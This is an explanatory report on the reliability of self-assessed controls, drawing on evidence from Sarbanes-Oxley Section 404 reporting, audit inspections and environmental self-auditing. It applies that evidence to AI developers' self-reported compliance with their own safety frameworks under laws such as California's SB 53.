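# How reliable are self-assessed controls? Evidence from finance and environmental regulation, and lessons for AI safety frameworks

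## What a self-assessed control is and how its accuracy can be measured

A control is a procedure or safeguard that an organisation uses to prevent or catch a particular failure, such as a second signature on large payments or an alarm on a chemical tank. In much of finance and environmental regulation, the organisation itself judges whether its controls work and reports the result to a regulator or the public. Developers of advanced AI have begun to make similar reports when they state that they have followed their own safety policies. In the older fields, accountants, bank supervisors and economists have had decades to compare such reports with what others found when they checked.

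A restaurant fridge can illustrate most of the terms. The food has to stay below 5 °C, so a cook reads the thermometer twice a day, logs the temperature, and throws the food away if the fridge has been too warm. This routine is the control. Once a year the owner reviews it and signs a form telling the health department that it works, which is a self-assessment. Suppose the cooks have been copying down the previous day's figures. The form will include this problem only if the owner notices it (detection) and then reports it (disclosure). To check the owner's assessment, the department can require an outside auditor to test the routine and sign a formal opinion (an attestation), or send an inspector to repeat the reading with a second thermometer (a back-check).

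Auditors of US-listed companies use a more exact version of this. Under *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a deficiency can lie in a control's design or in its operation. A thermometer that hangs in the coldest corner is a design fault, because the log would mislead even if every cook were diligent. The copied figures are an operating fault. A deficiency counts as a material weakness when there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will get past the control. The accounts can therefore be correct while the weakness exists, so the PCAOB requires auditors to test the control itself and does not let them conclude that it works just because they found no errors.

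An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and which safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these frameworks describe tests and safeguards that developers intend to implement, so they don't show whether a developer has done so. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders often cannot tell, and that a company's own board may not be able to either. The developer sets the thresholds, runs the tests, applies the safeguards and then announces that it has complied, which makes the announcement a self-assessment like the restaurant owner's form.

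California has so far not required outside audits of whether AI developers comply with their own safety frameworks. Under the state's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the act also prohibits materially false statements about compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Outside assessments do exist, but most rely on public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

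Compliance is also narrower than adequacy, and Homewood and colleagues treat the two separately. Someone reviewing the restaurant's compliance checks that the cook really read the thermometer, while a review of adequacy would examine whether two readings a day are enough to keep customers from falling ill. Similarly, a developer could comply fully with a weak framework.

### What a clean report is worth

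When an organisation reports no weaknesses in its controls, the controls may be sound, they may have a weakness that nobody in the organisation has found, or somebody may have found one and kept quiet. Counting reported problems does not help much to distinguish these cases. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) give the example of a division head who tells headquarters of only a few breaches of the company's code of conduct. Headquarters may be unable to infer from the low number how well that manager monitors the division.

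In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 30 have a weakness. Ten of those 30 report it, and none of the other 70 firms reports one.

| | Reports a weakness | Reports that all is well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a weakness | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Has sound controls | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Before reading anything, an investor would put the chance that a given firm has a weakness at 30%. After reading a clean report the investor should put it at 20 in 90, or 22%. That is not much of a drop for a document whose whole purpose is to reassure. Now let an outside check expose 24 of the 30 weak firms. Only 76 firms come through clean, 6 of them wrongly, and the chance falls to about 8%. In general, if a share $w$ of firms have a weakness and a share $d$ of those weaknesses come to light, the chance that a firm with a clean report has one is

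$$\frac{w(1-d)}{1-wd}.$$

The share of clean reports that are correct is easily confused with the share of weaknesses that firms report. Suppose only 5 firms in 100 have a weakness and, as before, one in three of those admits it. Then more than 96% of clean reports are correct, and a regulator could truthfully call self-assessment highly accurate, even though two thirds of the weaknesses went unreported. Much of the evidence from finance and environmental regulation concerns $d$, the share of real problems that are disclosed. Working out how many clean reports are wrong also requires $w$, which is usually harder to get.

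### Finding out who really had a weakness

Readers can count the firms in each column of the table from the reports, but sorting them into the weak and sound rows is harder because it requires a benchmark other than the firms' own assessments. Researchers have four such benchmarks, each prone to a different kind of error.

Researchers can wait until a control flaw leads to a restatement, which is a correction of accounts a company has already published, and then check whether the company's control report for the year of the error admitted the flaw. Rice and Weber, in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, did this for US companies and found that 32.4% had admitted it, close to the one in three of the example. But such a sample contains only weaknesses that led to an error somebody noticed. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*,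 a paper on research that uses restatements, treats this as a problem of partial observability, because a company with no restatement may have had correct accounts or wrong accounts that nobody caught.

The resulting bias can go in either direction. Auditors who know of a weakness are supposed to adjust their other tests to it, so firms that admit one may end up with fewer errors in their published accounts. Suppose 2 of the 10 firms that admitted a weakness later restate, compared with 8 of the 20 that didn't admit theirs. A researcher who looks only at firms that restated would find 2 admissions in 10 cases and estimate the admission rate at 20%, when the true rate is 33% (10 of 30). If admitting a weakness instead draws attention that exposes more of a firm's errors, the estimate will be too high. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to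 a restatement.

A second inspection of the same item avoids the wait. A supervisor re-grades the same loans or re-inspects the same factory, and the difference between the two results is the divergence. However, inspectors also miss things. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection*, therefore fitted two equations to US tax data, one for how much filers evaded and another for the fraction that examiners detected, since examiners differ in how much they find. Firms can also make an inspector's job harder. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence of firms reducing their own "inspectability". Both problems make firms' self-assessments look more accurate than they are. If a firm admits 10 of its 30 weaknesses and an inspector finds 24, including those 10, a researcher who treats the inspector's list as complete will calculate an admission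 rate of 42% (10 in 24) instead of 33% (10 in 30).

Selection is also a problem, because agencies tend to inspect the firms they already suspect, and findings from those firms are weak evidence about the rest. Some differences between a firm's assessment and the inspector's have nothing to do with accuracy, since the inspector may apply a stricter definition or arrive three months later.

An independent instrument removes human judgement from at least one of the two readings. A sealed temperature recorder in a restaurant fridge gives the same reading whoever owns the restaurant, and so does an air monitor at a factory fence. But these instruments measure the outcome, not the control. The recorder can show that the fridge was warm overnight, but not whether the cook read the thermometer the next morning. An air monitor measures a concentration, which somebody must convert into tonnes emitted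 using assumptions about wind and neighbouring sources, and an error in the conversion looks just like a false report by the factory. The method also works only for failures that leave a physical trace.

The cleanest design is random assignment, in which an agency draws lots to decide which firms assess themselves and which get an inspector. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) analyses an experiment in which the Norwegian environmental agency did this. Because chance rather than suspicion determines who is inspected, the two groups should have the same underlying rate of problems, apart from luck. Inspectors still miss some problems, so the comparison understates the shortfall in self-assessment. With the example's numbers, self-assessment would find weaknesses in 10% of firms and inspection in 24%, a gap of 14 percentage points when the true shortfall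 is 20. With 100 firms in each group, luck could easily move that gap by ten points either way. The design therefore needs a large population of fairly similar firms, as well as an agency willing to draw lots. A comparison of groups also cannot identify which firms' reports were false.

### When a false report pays

A firm that knows about a weakness in its controls must decide whether to report it. The usual account of that decision comes from the economics of law enforcement, which Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, trace back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. In their model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction $r$ for certain, or keep quiet and pay a larger sanction $s$ with probability $p$, the chance that the authority finds out. A person who cares only about the average sanction reports if $r \le ps$. By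 the same reasoning, a false report is worthwhile when the gain from it exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty.

Suppose that admitting a weakness would cost a company $2 million in repairs and higher loan costs. If a false report has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must reach $20 million before honesty is the cheaper choice. If the chance is 40%, $5 million is enough. Kaplow and Shavell show that if $p$ is the chance of detection and $s$ is the penalty for those who are caught, an authority can set the penalty for confessing at $ps$ or just below. Everyone who has caused harm then reports it, harmful acts are no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of inspecting those who confessed. This is the best theoretical argument for self-reporting, but it depends on the authority continuing to inspect those who report nothing, because no penalty is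 large enough when $p$ is zero. In practice, $s$ is also limited by what a firm can pay, and firms can lower $p$ by hiding things well.

### Honest error and concealment

All of this assumes that the firm knows whether it is complying, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) observe in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that it often does not. They cite an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities. A firm that has overlooked a leak is not lying when it fails to report it, so a heavier penalty for lying will not change what it reports.

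Penalties can discourage firms from looking for their own violations. The brewer Coors reviewed its Colorado operations at considerable cost and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the finding, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that the state would not otherwise have known about. Pfaff and Sanchirico model why other firms might then choose not to look. Looking for problems costs money and makes the regulator more likely to learn of any that the firm finds but doesn't fix.

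An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. A plant does $100,000 of harm, and the regulator would find out half the time if the firm has investigated and a fifth of the time if it has not. A fine of $200,000 gives a firm that investigates the right incentive to repair, because the fine it expects to pay equals the harm. But a firm that doesn't investigate expects to pay only $40,000. If investigation costs $5,000 and repair $60,000, the firm will choose not to investigate, although society would be $35,000 better off if it investigated and made the repair. The model's solution is to charge firms that did not investigate a higher fine, here $500,000, so that they also expect to pay $100,000 on average. This is hard to apply because a regulator can rarely observe how thoroughly a firm investigated.

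The measured rate of honest error depends on what is counted. In a study of 5,793 US restatements from 2013 to 2022, summarised by NACD, an association of company directors, 3% involved fraud. Gillette finds in *Accounting Restatements* that companies that invest less in accounting, judged by late filings and spelling mistakes in annual reports, are more likely to restate the following year. Investors seem to care whether a misstatement was deliberate. Hennes and colleagues found that share prices fell by 2% when a company announced a restatement that appeared to correct an error, and by 14% when the misstatement appeared deliberate.

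The 3% covers only discovered fraud in the accounts, not false reports on controls. Even when a bookkeeping mistake is innocent, managers may have known that the controls were poor and still signed a statement that they were effective.

Staff, money, clearer rules and some reward for looking reduce ignorance, whereas a higher chance of detection or a larger penalty reduces concealment. California's legislators made a similar distinction in SB 53. Its ban on false statements does not apply, as DLA Piper (2025) reports, to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the ...". Good faith alone would protect a developer that never ran the test, so the reasonableness requirement has to give developers a reason to look, as the higher fine for not looking does in the model.

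Outside inspection can expose a weakness whatever the firm's reason for not reporting it, but it seldom reveals that reason. Telle treats the Norwegian gap as evidence of evasion but concedes in a footnote that some of it may be due to ignorance of the rules, "more or less self-imposed", or that the two kinds of audit may pick up different violations.

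## US companies' reports on their own financial controls

Since 2004, large listed companies in the United States have had to publish a yearly assessment of their own financial controls. Congress imposed this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that had disguised their performance. Scarborough and Taylor note that the provision, Section 404, takes up only two paragraphs of the 66-page law, and that each paragraph assigns a task to a different party.

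Under 404(a), management must include a control report in the company's annual report. In it, management accepts responsibility for the controls, names the framework it used to evaluate them, and concludes whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must publish an attestation. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022), larger US companies had to comply with both from November 2004. Smaller companies had to comply with only 404(a) from December 2007, and Congress later exempted them from 404(b). So for the first three years, almost every control report came with an auditor's opinion.

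Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, point out that a company need not disclose a weakness it fixes before year-end. They add that managers committing fraud may be especially keen to make such fixes, since disclosing a weakness draws attention to the accounts.

Accountants sort control flaws into three grades, which are, from least to most severe, deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses. The Italian data in Azzali and Mazza (2014) have the same three grades. A significant deficiency deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting. Suppose a clerk can both enter and approve payments. If the clerk handles only petty cash, this is probably a deficiency. If the sums are large but a manager checks the bank statement every month, it might be a significant deficiency. If nobody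 checks and the clerk can move enough money to distort the accounts, it is a material weakness.

A company must call its controls ineffective only if they have a material weakness. It can therefore find and record a flaw but still publish a clean report because it graded the flaw one step lower. This grading, which comes between detection and disclosure, depends heavily on judgement.

The published reports give little indication of whether management or the auditor found a weakness. For fiscal 2021, Audit Analytics counted 1,595 management reports that called controls ineffective, of which 1,398 came from companies without an auditor's attestation. The other 197 matched the number of adverse opinions that auditors issued that year. The same subtraction for 2020 gives 153, again matching the auditors' total. Where both parties report, they seem to settle any disagreement before publication,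 so an outsider cannot tell whether management would have admitted the weakness without an auditor's involvement.

### Companies that later corrected their accounts

Rice and Weber studied only companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be linked to a control weakness that existed when the wrong figures were published. They found that 32.4% of these companies had reported the weakness before restating. The rest had wrongly told investors that their controls were effective. Earlier researchers had mostly compared companies that reported weaknesses with companies that didn't, which confuses having a weakness with reporting one.

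Rice and Weber also found that, among companies with a material weakness, the share that admitted it fell over time. This makes it doubtful that the drop in reported weaknesses during those years reflected better controls, because better controls would reduce the number of companies with a weakness without making the remaining ones less likely to admit it. The share could also have fallen without companies hiding anything, if they repaired their most obvious weaknesses first and those that remained were harder to find.

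Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditors more for work other than the audit. A company about to raise money has an obvious reason not to disclose weaknesses, and an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract has a reason not to insist on it. The link with size is harder to interpret. If companies failed to report weaknesses mainly because they didn't know about them, one might expect large companies to report more of theirs, since they have more staff to look for flaws. But large companies also have more places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

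Reporting was more common where the auditor had put in more effort, and among companies that were in financial distress, had reported control problems before, or had recently changed their auditor or management. New managers can blame their predecessors for a weakness, but they may also notice problems that the old managers had stopped seeing. Rice and Weber conclude that incentives affect both detection and disclosure. These findings are correlations, so they don't show how much of the non-reporting was deliberate.

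*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* makes a smaller comparison, between 56 companies that admitted weaknesses only in amended versions of their first Section 404 reports and 344 that reported theirs in the original versions. Late admission was again linked to company size, the share of the auditor's fees that came from non-audit work, and having a Big Four auditor (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG or PricewaterhouseCoopers).

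Many of these reports had been audited, so the 32.4% figure does not measure how accurate companies are on their own. When an audited report left out a weakness, both management and the auditor had missed it, graded it too low or kept quiet about it. Management alone might have done worse, but a sample of this kind cannot show by how much.

Rice and Weber say their caution about weaknesses that never lead to a restatement applies particularly to their finding that clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report weaknesses. The same auditor examines both the controls and the accounts. If a good auditor discovers a weakness and catches the resulting error before publication, the company doesn't have to restate its accounts and so doesn't enter the sample. The sample is left with the cases that the auditor handled badly, which may make the large firms look worse than they are.

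Hindsight also makes it hard to count false reports. Whether a flaw is a material weakness depends on the chance that it will let a large error through, and that chance looks much higher once an error has got through. Donelson and colleagues observe that auditors routinely amend their control reports when a company restates. Some companies that had not reported a weakness may therefore have made a defensible judgement and changed it only because an error had come to light. The true rate of false reports would then be lower than two thirds, though hindsight is unlikely to account for most of them.

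Research on fraud gives a similar figure from a differently chosen sample. Donelson and colleagues examined auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 and frauds revealed afterwards, up to 2010. Reports of material weaknesses preceded almost 30% of the frauds, according to Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud*. This isn't quite the same measure, because top managers can override controls that otherwise work well, so a clean report on such a company may have been accurate.

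Fraud later emerged at 2.49% of the companies that reported a weakness, compared with 0.92% of otherwise similar companies that did not. Reporting a weakness might itself prompt lawyers and regulators to investigate, so the researchers excluded frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the report, and the association remained. It came entirely from company-wide weaknesses, such as a poor internal audit function, rather than flaws in a single account. Investors were therefore right to take a reported weakness seriously, but most of the frauds emerged at companies that had not reported one.

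### Who finds the flaws and who grades them

A 2011 study by Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham, as summarised in Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors*, used auditors' files to examine what happens before management and auditors agree on a conclusion. The samples came from several audit firms and covered 2004 and 2005, the first years of Section 404. Auditors had detected 72% of the control deficiencies, and management had detected the rest. Many companies that received clean opinions had numerous control flaws, which is possible because flaws below the most serious grade don't prevent a clean opinion.

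The 72% is a share of the flaws in the auditors' records, so it may overstate how many flaws companies would miss if nobody else looked. It can depend on how management and the auditor divide the work. In a hypothetical company with 100 flaws, management finds 50 and repairs 30 of them before the auditor starts keeping a list. The auditor then records the 20 that management has found but not yet repaired and discovers the other 50. The auditor is therefore credited with finding 50 of the 70 recorded flaws, or 71%, although management found half of the original 100.

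Managers may also search less thoroughly because they know an auditor is coming. Without an auditor, some of them would presumably do more of the work themselves, and the loss would be smaller than 72% suggests. At this early date, companies were also doing these assessments for the first time, and many were probably not very good at it.

Some features of the arrangement have the opposite effect. Where management finished its tests before the auditor arrived, it had already had a chance to find whatever the auditor found. Neither party's list includes flaws that both missed, so management's true detection rate is lower than its share of the list. On balance, 72% probably overstates the share of flaws that would go unfound without auditors. Even so, the auditors in the invented example found half of all the flaws, and their share fell that low only because many flaws were repaired early.

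Bedard and Graham also found that when management did detect a deficiency, it often rated it as less severe than the auditor did. The order of testing cannot so easily explain this difference, because both were judging the same flaw. The disagreement alone doesn't prove that management was wrong, since managers may know about other safeguards that make the flaw less dangerous, and auditors may grade severely because they fear being sued. But management's ratings tended to favour keeping flaws out of the public report. A company with no auditor to challenge its ratings could therefore be good at detecting flaws and still disclose them poorly.

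This study and Rice and Weber's don't conflict, because they counted different things. Bedard and Graham counted flaws of every grade that somebody had found, and auditors had found most of them. Rice and Weber counted only serious weaknesses that had already let an error through, most of which auditors had failed to report. An auditor can find dozens of small flaws at a company and still miss a serious one, or find it and agree to call it a significant deficiency.

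### The penalty for candour

In a 2015 paper, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu tested whether companies that hid a weakness suffered for it later. If they did, companies would have less incentive to keep quiet. The paper followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported material weaknesses before the restatement. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged a weakness once they restated.

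These counts also give another estimate of how many companies warn investors. Of all 659 companies, 134 (20%) had given a warning. But 211 companies never acknowledged a weakness, and some of those may have made an honest mistake despite sound controls. If we leave out all 211, the share rises to 134 of 448, or 30%, which is close to the figure from 2012.

The researchers then compared what happened to the two groups after their restatements, adjusting for the size of the misstatement, how long it had lasted and how the stock market reacted to the news. Companies that had given a warning did no better on any of the four outcomes, and usually did worse.

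| After the restatement | How much likelier if the company had warned investors |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | about 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of top management | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

The evidence was weaker for SEC sanctions than for the other penalties. The pattern held even among cases with signs of intentional misstatement, where one would most expect the authorities to punish a false control report. Rice, Weber and Wu think the reason is that executives find it harder to claim they didn't know about the conditions that led to the error after signing a report that admitted a weakness than after signing a clean report.

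Some of these outcomes may not be punishments for candour. A board might reasonably dismiss a finance chief who knew about a weakness and failed to repair it. Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse controls in ways that the adjustments did not capture. But the companies that gave no warning had failed to meet a legal requirement, and the researchers found no sign that anyone penalised them for it.

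Kaplow and Shavell's argument for self-reporting depends on punishing people less if they confess than if they are caught. Companies that restated their accounts faced a larger penalty if they had disclosed weak controls beforehand. Suppose a company discovers a weakness in November, too late to fix it by the end of the year. Disclosing it would cost $2 million immediately. There is a 10% chance that the accounts will turn out to be wrong, which would cost the company $40 million if it had kept quiet and $50 million if it had given a warning. On average, keeping quiet would therefore cost $4 million and disclosing would cost $7 million.

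Disclosing a weakness would leave the company in this example better off only if it reduced the chance of a restatement from 10% to below 4%. That could happen if disclosure led the auditor to check the accounts more carefully. Rice, Weber and Wu could not observe this benefit, because their sample of 659 excludes companies that warned investors and then avoided a restatement. Their result therefore applies to companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, and it does not prove that every company with a weakness should expect to be worse off for disclosing it.

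The incentive also affects what companies do before they decide whether to disclose a flaw, and it can do so without anyone telling an outright lie. If knowing about a flaw is what puts executives at risk, they have a reason not to look very hard, like the firms in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model of environmental audits. They also have a reason to give a borderline flaw the lower grade.

Daniel Goelzer, a former acting chairman of the PCAOB, warned companies not to treat Rice, Weber and Wu's study as advice. Writing for Global Compliance News, he argued that if the SEC found evidence that a company had intentionally withheld a material weakness, it would probably take action against the individuals responsible, including audit committee members who knew. That threat deters people who have left written evidence of what they knew much more than it deters executives who avoided finding out, or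 who can defend a generous assessment as a matter of judgement. Rice, Weber and Wu concede that the amount of judgement in control reports makes strict enforcement difficult, although they want more enforcement.

### How well auditors test controls

The PCAOB inspects auditors' work by reviewing parts of selected audits each year. Its most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

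Some of the failures in control audits are quite basic. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes auditors who tested a control partway through the year and then did not check, or even ask, whether it still worked at year-end. Others, particularly in audits of smaller companies, did not test whether one person could prepare and post ledger entries without approval. Auditors are also supposed to correct management when it grades a flaw too leniently, but they can be too lenient themselves. In one example, a team relied on secondary controls to conclude that a flaw was not a material weakness, but those controls did not cover all the risks of inaccurate or unauthorised sales orders and prices.

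Inspectors reported Part I.A deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The rate fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). At the Big Four, it fell from 26% to 20% to 8% over the same years. These figures are a rough guide to control audits because they combine opinions on controls with opinions on the accounts, and about four in ten of the audits reviewed in 2024 did not include a control audit.

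The PCAOB also chooses many audits because they look risky, which pushes the overall rate up. In 2024 it expected to report Part I.A deficiencies in 37% of the audits selected for risk and 19% of those selected at random. The random figure is the better guide to an ordinary audit, but it is unstable. A year earlier it was 39%, almost the same as the figure for audits selected for risk.

A company's controls can be sound even if its audit was deficient. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the auditors' trade body, the Center for Audit Quality, emphasises this and notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. This is reassuring about the accounts but less so about the controls, since a weak control may not have let an error through yet. The PCAOB says that inspectors usually lack the information to tell whether an undetected weakness exists, and that only further work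 by the auditor can determine this. That work sometimes uncovers a weakness the auditor had missed.

The latest improvement is also open to some doubt. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have put the Big Four's rate at between 14% and 17% in 2025. The rate instead fell to 8%, and the post estimates the probability that luck alone produced this fall at 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 37% to 5% in two years. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and the post suggests that the board or the SEC removed some of them, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

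Favouritism towards the largest firms would not fully explain the wider results. Among US firms outside the global networks that the PCAOB inspects every year, the rate fell even further, from 52% to 18%. But Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which counts against a general loss of rigour as the explanation. Auditors may have improved. The PCAOB attributed the previous year's progress to more work in person, better training and closer supervision, but its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October 2026 that it was still trying to identify what had produced the new results.

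A control could pass even a thorough audit and still fail to stop an error. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a House committee that companies have come to design controls for "auditability rather than effectiveness", with too much weight on documents and checklists. Inspectors who check whether auditors followed the standard would not necessarily notice this problem, because the criticism is of what auditors look for.

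Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis now wants inspectors to make more use of audit firms' internal assessments when deciding which clients and accounts to examine. He said the change could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. However, if an audit firm overlooked or understated a risk, inspectors would be less likely to examine its work in that area, unless the PCAOB still chose some audits at random.

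## What changed when smaller US companies were excused from outside audits of controls

Because auditors had checked many of the reports that Rice and Weber studied, small companies provide a better test of self-assessment alone. They must publish management's assessment of their controls, but most have never had to pay an auditor to check it.

Between 2003 and 2009, the SEC repeatedly delayed Section 404 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, according to its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). Attestation never took effect for these companies, and Congress made the exemption permanent in July 2010. It then covered about 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies, according to *Internal Controls* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which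 audits federal programmes for Congress.

Congress and the SEC have since widened the exemption twice, as GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes. In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed companies for up to five years, as long as their revenue stays under a ceiling, now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Many of these companies are biotechnology firms that spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

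A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with a float of $76 million, except that only the larger one needs an attestation. Any difference between their control reports should therefore come mostly from the audit. Few companies are that close to the $75 million cut-off, so researchers compare broader groups or follow companies before and after a rule changes. Companies can also stay below the cut-off deliberately, for example by borrowing instead of issuing shares. The SEC cites several studies that found unusually many companies just below a cut-off, although one found that this bunching had almost disappeared at $75 million after 2009.

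From 2021 to 2024, managers called their controls ineffective at 42% of the small companies exempt from an auditor's attestation, 16% of mid-sized companies and 5% of the largest, according to the SEC. These raw figures are a misleading measure of candor, because the exempt companies probably just have more weaknesses. For example, a company with two bookkeepers cannot easily stop the person who enters payments from also approving them. Audited companies can also repair what the auditor finds before the year-end report.

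### What unreported weaknesses cost

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that 9.3% of the exempt companies that had called their controls effective had a weakness they didn't report, according to Free Writings' *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018). With attestation, the estimated share falls to 5.8%. No auditor had given an opinion on the exempt companies' controls, so the researchers had to infer which clean reports were wrong, and the percentages depend on the accuracy of that inference.

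Both percentages are shares of clean reports, so about 93 in every 1,000 would be wrong without attestation and 58 with it. An auditor would prevent a little over a third of these errors.

The estimate appears much more favorable to self-assessment than Rice and Weber's finding that only 32.4% of restating companies had admitted a weakness. Since 2013, around 40% of small companies without an attestation have reported ineffective controls, according to Audit Analytics (2020). If 40 companies in 100 report a weakness and 9.3% of the other 60 have one they don't report, then about 40 of every 46 companies with a weakness disclose it, or 87%. Even if only 30 companies in 100 report one, the share is above 80%.

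Part of the explanation is that Rice and Weber counted only weaknesses that had already let an error into the accounts. Small companies lose little by admitting many of the weaknesses they report. Audit Analytics found that the usual reasons were staffing problems, such as poor training or too few people to divide up sensitive tasks. An investor in a tiny company could probably guess that these problems exist. Ge and her colleagues' method may also have missed well-hidden weaknesses, which would make the 9.3% too low.

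Companies do not always fix the weaknesses they disclose. The SEC found that 69% of the small, exempt companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had done so for four years in a row, compared with 30% of mid-sized companies and 11% of the largest. Some small companies may be unable to afford another accountant, but disclosure alone seems to put little pressure on them to find the money.

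Ge and colleagues then compared the savings from the exemption with its costs. To measure the savings, they looked at how much faster audit fees had grown at companies that needed an attestation. The difference averaged $73,165 a year, and they estimated total savings of $388 million from 2007 to 2014. (That total equals $73,165 multiplied by 5,302, so the 5,302 exempt "firms" in Free Writings' summary are evidently yearly observations, with many companies counted more than once.)

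The researchers estimated the costs from the later earnings and share prices of the suspected misreporters. Companies that had not disclosed a weakness, and so had not repaired it, earned an estimated $719 million less. Their market value also fell by $935 million, a drop that would have come sooner if investors had known about the weaknesses.

The $935 million reflects a delay in a fall in share prices that would have happened anyway, and most of it is a transfer between shareholders. Someone who bought shares during the delay overpaid the seller, but an investor who held shares throughout lost nothing from the delay itself. The delay is unfair to the buyers, and it may make investors warier of small companies in general. Adding the two costs and subtracting the fees gives about $1.27 billion, which therefore overstates investors' losses from the exemption.

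The $719 million loss falls only on shareholders of the misreporting companies, whereas shareholders of every exempt company share the $388 million saved on fees. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of small companies is exposed to both, so it can reasonably compare the two figures. A family with most of its money in one well-run company would pay for attestation and get little benefit.

Even the pension fund's answer depends on the total cost of attestation, which the SEC put at $210,000 per company per year in 2019. At that price, skipping 5,302 yearly audits would save $1.1 billion, more than the $719 million. The SEC's figure may be too high for companies this small, but $73,165 is probably too low because it leaves out the time of the company's own staff.

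GAO looked at audit fees again in 2025, using a sample of 98 companies. In the year a company lost its exemption, its audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to test the controls in advance. They rose by another $47,000 the year after. One biotechnology company expected that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. GAO warns that the results from this sample do not generalise to all US public companies.

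### When small companies began to assess themselves

The best evidence that self-assessment has some effect without an outside audit comes from Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*. They took advantage of the rules reaching small companies at different times. Companies above the cut-off had their first control audits from 2004, while those below it published their first management reports about three years later, without an outside audit of their controls. Before these changes, both groups had faced only lighter disclosure requirements.

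The share of companies disclosing a material weakness rose substantially when the control audits began. Among exempt companies, the share rose by a similar amount when they published their first management reports, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Audit fees more than doubled for companies having their first control audit in 2004 and then stayed high, whereas fees at exempt companies grew by about 10% a year. Kinney and Shepardson conclude that management reports combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cost-effective alternative for small firms.

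An auditor still checked the exempt companies' accounts every year. If the auditor finds that a company has counted the same sale twice, management will struggle to sign a statement that its controls over sales are effective. Kinney and Shepardson's results also suggest that tracing the causes of known accounting mistakes could reveal many weaknesses even without a management report. Self-assessment might therefore achieve much less in a field where nobody independently checks the output.

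Disclosure can also rise by similar amounts in both groups without being similarly accurate. If it rose from 5% to 20% of companies in each group, but 25% of audited companies and 40% of exempt ones had a weakness, the audited companies would be disclosing four fifths of their weaknesses and the exempt companies only half. Exempt companies probably have more weaknesses, so the true gap in accuracy may be wider than the gap in disclosure. The exempt companies had also had three years to watch larger companies learn how to do the assessments.

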